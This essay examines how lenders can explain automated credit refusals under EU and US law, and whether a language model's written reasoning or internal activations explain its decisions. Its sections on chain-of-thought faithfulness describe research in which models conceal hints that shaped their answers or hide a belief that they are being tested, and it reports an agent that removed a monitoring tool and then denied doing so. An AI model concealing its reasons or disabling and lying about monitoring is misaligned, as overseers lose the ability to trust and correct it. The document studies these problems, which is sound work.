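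The leading ruling on how much a company must explain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet rated CK's credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrets protected the rest. It also sent CK a score indicating very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

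An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the company should disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after, so that CK could check the answer.

The Court of Justice held instead that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used. The Court added that, for a credit profile, a national court could accept a statement of how far different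 data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it arrived at its real assessment if that differed from the score it sent to CK.

The Court derived these requirements from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, and they cannot do that properly without understanding the reasons for it. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must therefore give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

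Article 86 of the AI Act can also apply when a human makes the final decision. The text in the European Commission's *Article 86* entitles the affected person to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer, covering the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a system for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

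Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC reads this to mean that it does not apply if the person can get an explanation under the GDPR (*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). Article 86 would therefore matter most to the applicant if one of the lender's employees had looked at the score and then refused the loan.

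The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not postpone Article 86. But the right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start to apply only on 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. The most natural reading is that the right is already law but nobody can use it before that date. Even then, it would not cover a system that was already in use unless the system's design had changed significantly since.

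BEUC wants official guidelines to interpret Article 86 broadly, so that an explanation would help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as ineffective human oversight or poor validation. Under this interpretation, the lender's file would be very useful, because it includes the waiver of the employee check but no test of prompt version 12. However, the article itself mentions only the role of the system and the main elements of the decision.

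American law is more specific. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons. According to Guda and colleagues, these reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. In a September 2023 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders using AI or complex models could not choose reasons from the checklist on the regulation's sample form unless those reasons reflected the actual factors.

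The bureau withdrew the circular, along with other guidance, as of 12 May 2025. The requirement still applies because it comes from Regulation B itself, and the regulation's 2026 amendments left it in place. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, however, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

A refusal notice can therefore be accurate without revealing a mistake. If the document reader misread the applicant's payslip, "insufficient income" would still correctly name the factor that lowered the score. To find the error, the applicant would also need the extracted income figure of 2,150 a month, which is in the log.

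### Five kinds of explanation

The differences between these duties are easier to see with a model that is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose that the lender used a points formula instead of version 2.3:

score = 300 + 2 × income − 150 × debt ratio − 40 × missed payments

Income is in thousands a year, and the debt ratio is the applicant's total debt divided by annual income. The pass mark is 280. An applicant who earns 38,000, has a debt ratio of 0.6 and has missed one payment scores 300 + 76 − 90 − 40 = 246, so the lender refuses the loan. The lender could explain this in several ways:

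- A *general description* covers how the system treats everyone: "We score income, debt and missed payments, and refuse anyone below 280."
- The *principal reasons* are the factors that did most to lower this applicant's score, such as the missed payment.
- A *counterfactual explanation* states which change in the input would have changed the outcome: "With no missed payment, you would have passed."
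- A *causal mechanism* is an account of how the inputs produced the output. Here it is the arithmetic. For a neural network, it would have to describe what the parts of the network compute and how they combine.
- A *justification* gives reasons for thinking that the rule is a good one, such as evidence that people who miss payments default more often.

An applicant can have one of these without the others. For example, someone may understand exactly how a missed payment lowered their score by 40 points and still think the penalty is outrageous.

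Regulation B requires principal reasons. The GDPR, as the Court of Justice reads it, requires the explanation to cover what the company did with the particular person's data, so a general description is not enough. The Court suggests a way to meet this duty that is close to a counterfactual explanation. Article 86 of the EU AI Act seems to require a mixture of general description and principal reasons. None of the three expressly requires a full causal mechanism or a justification.

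Auditors also distinguish what they need from what an affected person needs. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, lists auditability separately from transparency towards users and affected persons, so a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

The table shows how much the usual records supply when the system is a learned model whose rule no person wrote:

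| Kind of explanation | Logs | Tests | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description | Partly supplied: which steps ran | Partly supplied: typical behaviour | Supplied, if it is accurate and current |
| Principal reasons | Partly supplied: the inputs and the score | Absent | Partly supplied: which factors the model can use |
| Counterfactual explanation | Partly supplied: the original input and the pass mark | Partly supplied: what similar changes did in other cases | Absent |
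| Causal mechanism | Partly supplied: the order of the steps outside the model | Absent | Partly supplied: the model's design and training |
| Justification | Absent | Partly supplied: how well the model predicts repayment | Partly supplied: the lender's stated reasons |

Documentation usually supplies the general description, which is the least useful kind of explanation for someone who wants to contest one refusal. To give principal reasons and counterfactual explanations, the lender mainly needs a working copy of the model, which the table does not include.

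### The points formula

Suppose the log for this refusal contains only the score of 246 and the pass mark of 280. It shows that the applicant was 34 points short, but not which factor caused the shortfall.

Adding the inputs to the log would not be enough. Another lender might ignore income and missed payments and use the formula 360 − 190 × debt ratio, which would give the same applicant a score of 360 − 114 = 246. If both lenders logged the inputs, the score and the pass mark, their entries would be identical. But paying on time would have got the applicant a loan from the first lender and made no difference at the second. Janssen leaves explainability out of the criterion for what a log can establish, but the same kind of argument applies. The two decisions need different explanations but have the same entry, so the entry cannot contain the explanation.

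The first lender can find the answer by running its model again with one or more inputs changed:

| Change to the application | New score |
|---|---|
| No missed payment | 286 |
| Income of 55,000 | 280 |
| Debt ratio of 0.37 | 280.5 |
| Income of 45,000 and a debt ratio of 0.45 | 282.5 |

Any of these changes would have been enough to pass. The lender can say so only because it archived the model and can still run it, though for a formula this short, a paper copy would do. With only the log, it could not tell the applicant any of this.

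The lender still has to choose which of these changes to report. Removing the missed payment takes only one change, but the applicant cannot go back and pay on time. Reaching an income of 55,000 would require a rise of about 45 per cent. Paying off debt may be the most practical advice, though the amount would be almost 9,000. All the statements are true, and the lender can favour whichever suits it.

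Principal reasons involve a similar choice, even with a formula this simple. To say that a factor lowered the score, the lender has to compare the applicant with someone else. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable comparisons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. With some invented averages, the results are:

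| Factor | This applicant | Average at or just above the pass mark | Points lost | Average of all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 38 | 44 | 12 | 48 | 20 |
| Debt ratio | 0.60 | 0.58 | 3 | 0.40 | 30 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.4 | 24 | 0.7 | 12 |

The applicant's main problem is the missed payment when compared with people who only just passed, but debt when compared with all applicants. Debt hardly matters in the first comparison, and the missed payment matters least in the second. The lender could give either as the principal reason without an arithmetical mistake. The log entry for this applicant doesn't contain the averages for either group, so the lender would also need data about other applicants from around the same time.

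### When methods name different reasons

In the points formula, a missed payment always lowers the score by 40 points. In a neural network, its effect may depend on everything else in the application. Engineers therefore use attribution methods, which assign each input a share of one output. These methods can give different results even when they use the same comparison.

A small example shows why. Suppose that a network gives 340 points to an applicant with no warning signs. It subtracts 25 points for low income. It also subtracts 60 points for a high debt ratio or a missed payment, and still only 60 if the applicant has both. Our applicant has all three warning signs and scores 340 − 25 − 60 = 255, below the pass mark of 280.

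One method removes each warning sign by itself and measures how much the score improves. Without the low income, the applicant would score 280 and pass. Removing only the high debt ratio or only the missed payment would leave the score at 255, because either one alone lowers the score by the full 60 points. According to this method, income was the only reason for the refusal.

Another popular method calculates Shapley values, which come from game theory. It starts with an applicant who has no warning signs, adds the three signs one at a time in every possible order, and averages the points that each one removes. Low income always removes 25. The debt ratio removes 60 when it is added before the missed payment and nothing when it is added after, so its average is 30. The missed payment also averages 30.

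| Warning sign | Points, removing one at a time | Points, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 25 | 25 |
| High debt ratio | 0 | 30 |
| Missed payment | 0 | 30 |

If the refusal notice had room for one or two reasons, one method would give "income" and the other "debt and a missed payment". Both calculations are correct, but removing one sign at a time shows which single change would have helped, while the Shapley values divide the whole loss of 85 points among the signs.

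The difference could matter a great deal to the applicant. Someone who was told about the debt and the missed payment might pay off the debt, reapply while the missed payment was still on file, and get the same score of 255. An applicant told only about income would not learn that the debt and the missed payment together lowered the score by 60 points.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on four real datasets, including one about credit, and found that the methods often disagreed. Data scientists in the study often settled such disagreements with improvised rules of thumb. The study did not examine refusal notices, so it does not show how many lenders would have to change the reasons they give. But a lender with several methods available could pick the one that produces the least embarrassing reason.

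Some methods fit a simple formula to the network's behaviour on cases similar to one applicant's and report its weights. The result is easy to understand, but it describes an approximation of the network. If the approximation is poor, the lender would have explained a procedure it did not use, which would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement to explain what the company "actually applied".

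### A refusal that does not always recur

Now suppose that the lender gives the whole file to a language model, which answers "approve" or "refuse". The model ran once when the decision was made, and it refused. During the investigation, the lender runs the same model on the same file 200 times, and it refuses 170 times. The estimated refusal rate is 85 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

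The applicant's question now has two meanings. One is why the model refuses this file so often, which the lender can investigate by changing the file. Suppose the lender removes the missed payment and the model then refuses in only 60 of 200 runs. The missed payment has raised the refusal rate from about 30 to about 85 per cent, so the lender has good grounds for calling it a principal reason.

The other meaning is why the model refused on that occasion. Nothing in the file can explain the difference between the 170 refusals and the 30 approvals, because the file was the same each time. The difference comes from random choices in generating the answer or from small variations in the computation. If the lender had recorded enough to reproduce the exact run, it could say that a particular random number led to the refusal. That might be a true causal explanation, but the applicant could not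 use it, and the lender could hardly defend it as a reason to refuse a loan.

A counterfactual explanation also becomes uncertain. The lender cannot say that the applicant would have passed without the missed payment, because the model still refuses the improved file 30 per cent of the time, but the lender can put limits on the probability. If the 200 runs were repeated with the same random choices and no missed payment, 60 would end in refusal and 140 in approval. At most 60 of the original 170 refusals could remain, so at least 110 of them, or 65 per cent, would become approvals. At most 140 of them, or 82 per cent, could become approvals, because there are only 140 approvals in total. If these counts reflect the true rates, the chance that the missed payment made the difference on the day is between 65 and 82 per cent.

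A truthful letter could therefore read: "Our system refuses a file like yours about 85 per cent of the time. Without the missed payment, it would refuse about 30 per cent of the time." This explains the system's tendency to refuse such files. The applicant might reasonably ask for another run, since five independent runs would have about a 56 per cent chance of at least one approval.

The lender could reduce the problem by running the model 101 times on every application and following the majority. It would then almost certainly refuse this file every time. The refusal rate would determine the decision, so an explanation of the rate would also explain the refusal. This would take far more computation than a single run, and it would not help anyone the lender had already refused after a single run.

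A language model can also write out reasons for its answer, but whether those reasons describe what produced the answer is a separate question.

### Whether better logging would close the gap

The lender could have kept more records. It could have logged the exact input and random settings, archived every version of the model, and calculated the principal reasons at the time of the decision. With the points formula, this would probably be enough to satisfy both Regulation B and the GDPR, because the lender could run any comparison it liked, state the reasons in a refusal notice, and tell a European applicant how different data would have changed the score.

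If the lender uses several AI agents, it may need to log different kinds of events as well as more events. Guda and colleagues had to use the messages between agents, rather than the calls to each model, as the main evidence for which retrieved documents had contributed which factors to a decision. They also describe how responsibility can become unclear when one agent hands part of the work to another. If a score is not linked to the agent and the factors behind it, the lender cannot give a specific reason for the decision, even if the score is accurate.

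Better records would also help someone check whether an explanation is true. An applicant who is told "With no missed payment, you would have passed" cannot test it. CK received a good score from the same company whose assessment led to the refusal. The Court of Justice did not adopt the Viennese expert's list of information for checking the company's account, although it noted that people can separately access their own data and check whether it is correct. But the GDPR lets a data protection authority obtain all the information it needs for its work. If the lender has archived the model, the authority could rerun it and check whether the score would have been 286.

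None of this determines which comparison to use. The lender could write a rule in advance, such as comparing applicants with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and record that rule with each decision. This would be an improvement, because nobody could choose the most convenient reason after a complaint. But the lender would still have chosen the comparison, and a different choice could produce a different principal reason for the same refusal.

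Even a complete record of the neural network's calculations would not give the applicant a usable reason. Someone would still have to work out what the parts of the network do to identify the mechanism. This may not matter for most legal purposes, since none of the three duties expressly requires a mechanism.

The applicant may care most about whether the decision was justified. In the points formula, one missed payment takes away as many points as 20,000 of annual income adds. The applicant could accept every figure in the log and still object that this is far too much, or that the payment was late because of a bank's mistake. Test results showing that people who miss a payment default more often would support including missed payments in the formula, but they would not settle whether the lender should make an exception for a bank's mistake. The pass mark of 280 also depends on how many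 defaults the lender is willing to accept in return for making more loans. The lender's documentation may record who made that choice and why, but the applicant can still disagree with the reasons.

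## Whether a model's recorded reasoning explains its behaviour

Suppose again that a language model decides application 4417 from the whole file. Before it answers "refuse", it writes that 2,150 a month is a low income for a loan of this size, that the applicant has changed jobs twice in a year, and that the risk is therefore too high. If the harness saves this text, the lender's log contains a readable reason for this particular refusal, written before the refusal, and so seems to supply what the other records lacked.

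A language model's written reasoning, called a chain of thought, can affect its answer because each token the model produces depends on all the text before it. A model that refuses an application therefore calculates the word "refuse" partly from the reasoning it has just written. But the application file is also part of its input, so the applicant's postcode could push the model directly towards refusal without the reasoning mentioning it.

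Reasoning is *faithful* if the written reasons are the ones that shaped the output. If a model wrote that it was refusing an applicant because of a foreign surname, and the surname did decide the matter, the reasoning would be faithful even though the decision would be discriminatory. A sensible paragraph about income would be unfaithful if the model would have refused the applicant at any income. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) points out that early work on chains of thought was mainly about getting better answers, with little attention to whether the reasoning was faithful.

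### The hint experiment

Nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare with the written ones. Researchers get around this by planting a reason themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the following steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and picks B.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
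3. If the model now picks C, the hint counts as having influenced it. If it picks anything else, the case is left out.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

If the hint changed 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledged it in 40 of them, the faithfulness rate is 40 per cent.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted cues such as a pattern in the position of the right answers, or an opinion attributed to an authority. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two newer models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when a cue had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1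 39 per cent.

Young's own study, from March 2026, covered 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It used 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Faithfulness averaged 69.7 per cent, much higher than in the Anthropic study, but ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

The rate also depends heavily on who is counting. Young used two methods on the same answers. In the first, a language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the second, software searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table leaves out the sixth kind of hint, which reordered the options without adding any text:

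| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, phrase search first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

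The expert hint ranks second from bottom by one method and top by the other, probably because reasoning can mention the professor and then present C as the result of independent analysis. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint may not. Similarly, reasoning about a loan application could list the applicant's postcode without disclosing that it affected the decision.

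In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 74.8 per cent of the answers that the hint had changed, and left it out in about a quarter. Differences in method may also explain much of the gap between this rate and the earlier study's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the hosted model may have changed since the first study. The two rates therefore do not establish that models have become about twice as honest since 2025.

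### When the information comes from a file

A study from August 2026 comes closer to a lender's model reading a bank statement than quiz questions containing a professor's opinion do. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models, most of them released in 2026, tasks that involved a contested choice, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each task included a clue to the user's views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if the model had just fetched the user's emails. The clue either stated the user's preference outright or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails and browsing history.

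The researchers counted how often the reasoning behind answers that took the user's side recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this less often when the clue to the user's preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between tool and message clues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

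Some answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence, in which case there was no decision to follow those views for the reasoning to record. Answers followed the clue somewhat less often when it came from a tool, so coincidences might account for part of the difference. The study also concerned political and ethical leanings rather than credit. Still, an agent that fetches payslips and infers the applicant's circumstances from them gets its information in the way that left the fewest traces in the reasoning.

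Instructing a model to write better reasons may not solve the lender's problem. Gema and colleagues told models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer, then measured how often an answer followed the clue when the reasoning recorded no decision to do so. The instruction narrowed the gap in this rate between clues from tools and clues in user messages on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the reasoning recorded clues in user messages less often. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

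### Tasks that need written reasoning

These experiments arguably make recorded reasoning look less faithful than it is. A model can follow a hint in a single step, so it doesn't need to write about it. In a long calculation, it may need to write down intermediate results, because it can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues, and by Sydney Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review of the field, describes research that similarly found that the written steps influenced the answer more on problems requiring more computation, and in models trained specifically for reasoning.

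Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its recorded reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then letting the model finish. If the answer changes, the model was using the part they altered, and if it stays the same, the model probably did not need that part. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on Claude models in 2023 and, according to Young's summary, found that the effect varied substantially from task to task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes research by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept producing reasoning long after they had committed to an answer.

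A loan decision may include some tasks that require written working and others that don't. The model may well need written working to add up the repayments on four debts with different interest rates, and if an error in that working carries through to the total, it is fairly safe to conclude that the error made the total wrong. Deciding that a file looks too risky takes no such working. The model therefore probably had the least need to write the sentence that connects the facts to the refusal, which is the sentence the applicant most wants to rely on.

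*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises another objection, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to examine option C more closely and find a real argument for it. That argument would then have helped to produce the answer, and the written reasoning would be incomplete rather than false. The distinction is sound, so a low score in a hint experiment does not show that the written reasons were invented. However, an account that is true but incomplete can still omit the main reason, which matters to someone who is owed the principal reasons for a refusal.

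### A statement made at the time, or proof of a cause

One way to use a reasoning log as evidence is to treat it as a statement made at the time of the decision, which may show what information the model had. If the logged reasoning for application 4417 includes an income of 2,150 and the payslip shows 2,510, an investigator has good evidence that the model had the wrong figure when it made the decision. If the log includes the fact that the applicant is pregnant, and the lender's policy was to remove such information from the file, the policy has probably failed. The investigator should still look for the same item in the recorded input, because language models sometimes generate details that appear nowhere in their input.

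The second use is to prove that the stated reasons caused the refusal. The experiments give some support to the first use, since most of the influenced answers in Young's study came with reasoning that acknowledged the hint. They do not support the second use. Gema and colleagues point out that their measure shows whether the reasoning reports a decision to use the clue, not whether the reasoning produced the answer.

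For either use, if the recorded reasoning doesn't mention a factor, that is only weak evidence that the factor played no part. A model may have used the postcode without mentioning it. Chen and colleagues similarly concluded that monitoring a model's reasoning for safety can reveal unwanted behaviour but cannot rule it out.

An investigator can instead use the written reasons to decide what to test. In the earlier replay, the model refused the original file in 170 of 200 runs. Suppose the lender removes the two job changes cited in the reasoning, and the model refuses in 168 of 200 runs. The lender then restores them and changes only the postcode, and the model refuses in 90 of 200. Removing the job changes made no detectable difference, but changing the postcode, which the reasoning never mentioned, made a large one. The replay cannot show what caused the refusal on 3 March, but it is much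 better evidence about the model's tendency than the logged reasoning.

Like an engineer's early notes, a model's recorded reasoning has the advantage of predating any dispute. But people trust an engineer's notes partly because the engineer saw what happened and could describe it, and a language model may have no comparable access to the causes of its own output. Its reports of its actions also need checking against other records. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a monitoring tool and then falsely told the user that it had not (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

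### The text that reaches the log

Many systems keep only the model's final answer, which usually reveals less than the reasoning. Young searched both for words connected with the hint and found them, on average, in the reasoning in about 87.5 per cent of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6 per cent. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A keyword search is crude, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If the lender drafted its refusal letters from the model's final answers, the letters could omit influences recorded in the lender's own log.

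However, the lender may not be able to log the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) notes that some model families, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and OLMo-Think, expose it. Other providers may withhold the reasoning or return a summary, which can leave out an important clause. A hash chain would then prove only that nobody had altered the summary. The lender should therefore record in the log whether the text is the original reasoning, a summary or missing. An investigator should not treat the wording of a summary as the model's own.

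### Reading the model's internal activity

If the written reasoning is unreliable, investigators can look inside the model instead. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which encode the current state of the computation. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms in neural networks fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team had turned to work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may be getting less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to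 monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigations of misbehaviour also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is close to the applicant's question.

Tools that translate activations into ordinary text are among the more promising approaches. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the match, the more information the description carried. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down. The researchers corroborated the finding by independent methods.

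The descriptions raise the same problem of faithfulness. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the numbers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explicitly reward faithful or even readable descriptions. A fluent description could be partly wrong, which is why the corroboration mattered. According to Lindsey, monitors that Anthropic runs in production now use tools of this kind, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A court would have at least as much reason for caution, since a false finding of discrimination does far more harm than a false alarm in a monitor, which wastes an hour of someone's time.

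Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to tools for specific problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and colleagues, explained the change in December 2025. Cammarata is more optimistic about the original goal. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's informal essay from October 2026, argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled, and that most neurons can now be understood, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability technology, and presents the argument as a working hypothesis. But even if researchers understood what most neurons respond to, they would still have to work out how those neurons combined to produce a particular loan refusal.

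The tools would also need the model's activations for application 4417. The lender is unlikely to have saved these, since they take up far more space than the text. An investigator with an archived copy of the model could largely recompute them by running it on the recorded file and reasoning, without needing the model to generate the same words again. This works only if the log contains the original reasoning in full. A lender that rents its model and receives only a summary of the reasoning has neither the model nor the full text, so only the provider could carry out the examination.

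## Whether proof of careful development can replace an explanation

If a lender cannot rely on its model's written reasoning and cannot look inside the model because it rents it, the lender may have trouble telling an applicant why the system refused the loan. The lender could much more easily prove that it had built and tested the system carefully. Joanna Bryson's remark about "decent DevOps" suggests relying on this kind of proof, and Bryson had made the underlying argument several years earlier.

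### The argument from due care

The argument has three premises:

1. Accountability is about whether the responsible people took due care.
2. Records of how they designed, tested and released a system can show whether they did.
3. Auditors and courts already hold organisations to account without inspecting anyone's neurons.

Bryson concludes that nobody needs to know exactly how a learned model works in order to hold its makers to account.

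Bryson (2020) writes in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that "what matters for human justice is that humans do the right things". Even when a learning algorithm finds the rule, people choose the algorithm and the training data, and decide when the model is good enough to release and how to test for that. They can easily document these choices. When auditors examine a company, they look for audit trails or witnesses showing that staff followed the right procedures, and never examine how the employees' synapses work.

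In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), Bryson also argues that organisations should be liable for harm from their software unless they can prove due diligence. This would help an applicant who cannot see the lender's files. The lender would have to prove that it had tested prompt version 12, so the applicant would not have to discover that nobody had.

In an interview in *Memo to CXOs* (Alston, 2018), Bryson retold a story about a driver in Germany who had a stroke that left his eyes open and his hands on the wheel. The car's software registered him as alert and kept the car in its lane until it crashed. Prosecutors investigated the manufacturer but dropped the matter after the company showed that it had followed best practice.

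The computer scientist Joshua Kroll reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), he argues that anyone who deploys a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and that others can demand the reasons for that decision. They can examine the design, including the alternatives the designers rejected, and measure what the system does in practice. For example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and repay more often. Kroll thinks a careful review should reject such a model however strong the correlation, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy.

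Kroll goes further than Bryson by rejecting an individual right to explanation as a remedy for opacity. An explanation of one decision does not show whether a system treats a whole group unfairly. It can also mislead, because a system can plausibly explain a wrong answer and people tend to trust answers from machines. Bryson is less opposed to the right, but interprets it as a right to a demonstration of due process. In a blog post, Bryson (2019) wrote that people have enough of an explanation when they can assign accountability.

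### When care is not the issue

The first premise fits the German case well, because prosecutors were deciding whether anyone at the company had behaved criminally. It does not fit claims that do not depend on care, such as strict product liability. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues use strict liability as an example of a case where the defendant's explanation is irrelevant too, so this exception is not an argument for explanations.

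A person who contests a decision provides a better argument. Doshi-Velez and colleagues identify three conditions under which society expects decision-makers to explain themselves: the decision affected someone else, knowing whether it was wrong has some value, and there is some reason to suspect an error. Application 4417 meets all three. The lender's refusal affected the applicant, the lender could still reconsider, and its own February tests give a reason to suspect that the software misread a payslip.

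These conditions are matters of degree, and American law applies them unevenly. A judge must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge a mistake, but nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. Juries are a good precedent for Bryson's view, since the law accepts some of its most serious decisions solely because proper procedure was followed. However, lawmakers in the United States and the EU have given lenders duties closer to the judge's.

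Like Bryson, Doshi-Velez and colleagues write that explaining an AI system's decision does not require following the bits through the system, just as explaining a person's decision does not require following signals through the brain. But they do not conclude that a good development process is enough, because they still expect an explanation to identify the factors that mattered. Bryson's argument works against a demand for the full mechanism, but the applicant did not ask for that.

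Bryson allows for this more modest kind of explanation, noting that people can test even the most obscure system by varying its inputs and that logs can help explain its behaviour. Kroll likewise notes that people commonly review individual decisions to correct errors, citing the notices required by American credit law as an example. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether an affected person should be entitled to the result of such a review.

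### Documentation as a different kind of explanation

Process records can also show why a model should have a particular rule, a question that an explanation of the model leaves open. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes between a model whose rules nobody can follow and one whose rules people can follow but cannot make sense of. Suppose the lender could prove that its model lowers the score of anyone who applies after midnight. The applicant would know the rule but could still ask why a lender should have it.

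To judge that, Selbst and Barocas want to know what the developers were trying to achieve, what constraints they faced, how both shaped the model, and how staff use its output. One lender may train a model to predict default and another to predict profit. A local credit union might send borderline cases to a loan officer, while a larger bank might reject them automatically. Much of this happens outside the model, so even a perfect account of the model's calculations would omit it.

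They illustrate the value of such records with an invented lawsuit. A credit model uses data from social media, and journalists discover that it rejects Black applicants disproportionately often. Some of those applicants sue for discrimination, and their lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with creditworthiness. The engineer can only reply that "the data says so", and the company loses under a rule that requires an intuitive link between the two.

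If the company had to document its choices, the engineer might be able to show that the team had tested the model with and without the social media data and found that including it *reduced* the racial disparity. Forbidding the data would then make the outcome worse for the people who sued. The documents might also show that the company used the data because better measures were expensive, a reason that is harder to judge. Selbst and Barocas do not think either reason would automatically justify the model. Their example assumes that a court would allow a claim based on unequal effects under American credit law, which it might not.

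This is probably the best use of process records in a dispute about a learned model. But Selbst and Barocas call such records a "necessary complement" to an explanation of the model, not a substitute for one. The social media lawsuit concerns a policy that affected many people, and the records that might justify that policy could not show whether the model had scored a particular applicant correctly.

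### What a careful developer would have done

The second premise needs a standard to compare the records against. A doctor's lawyer can call other doctors to testify about what a competent doctor would have done. Software has no comparably settled standard. Choi (2020), in *Software as a Profession*, found that legal scholars had not decided what "reasonable care" means for software developers, leaving developers without meaningful guidance on which coding practices the law considers reasonable.

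Choi begins with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight control software contributed to two crashes that killed 189 and 157 people. Boeing said in its defense that it had followed the appropriate certification processes. According to later reports, its engineers had given the software more control over the flight path late in the design process, and its managers had not told the regulator or the airlines' pilots about the change. A certificate is poor evidence of care if the officials who issued it did not know about an important change.

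An app that the Iowa Democratic Party commissioned to report its 2020 caucus results is at the other extreme. On caucus night, the app crashed, locked out authorised users and misreported votes. A small team had built it in under two months, and nobody had tested it independently. Its developers replied that the app was simple and that their efforts were proportionate to the task. A court would need a standard for how much testing a simple app required to assess that defence, even though it sounds like a poor excuse after the failure.

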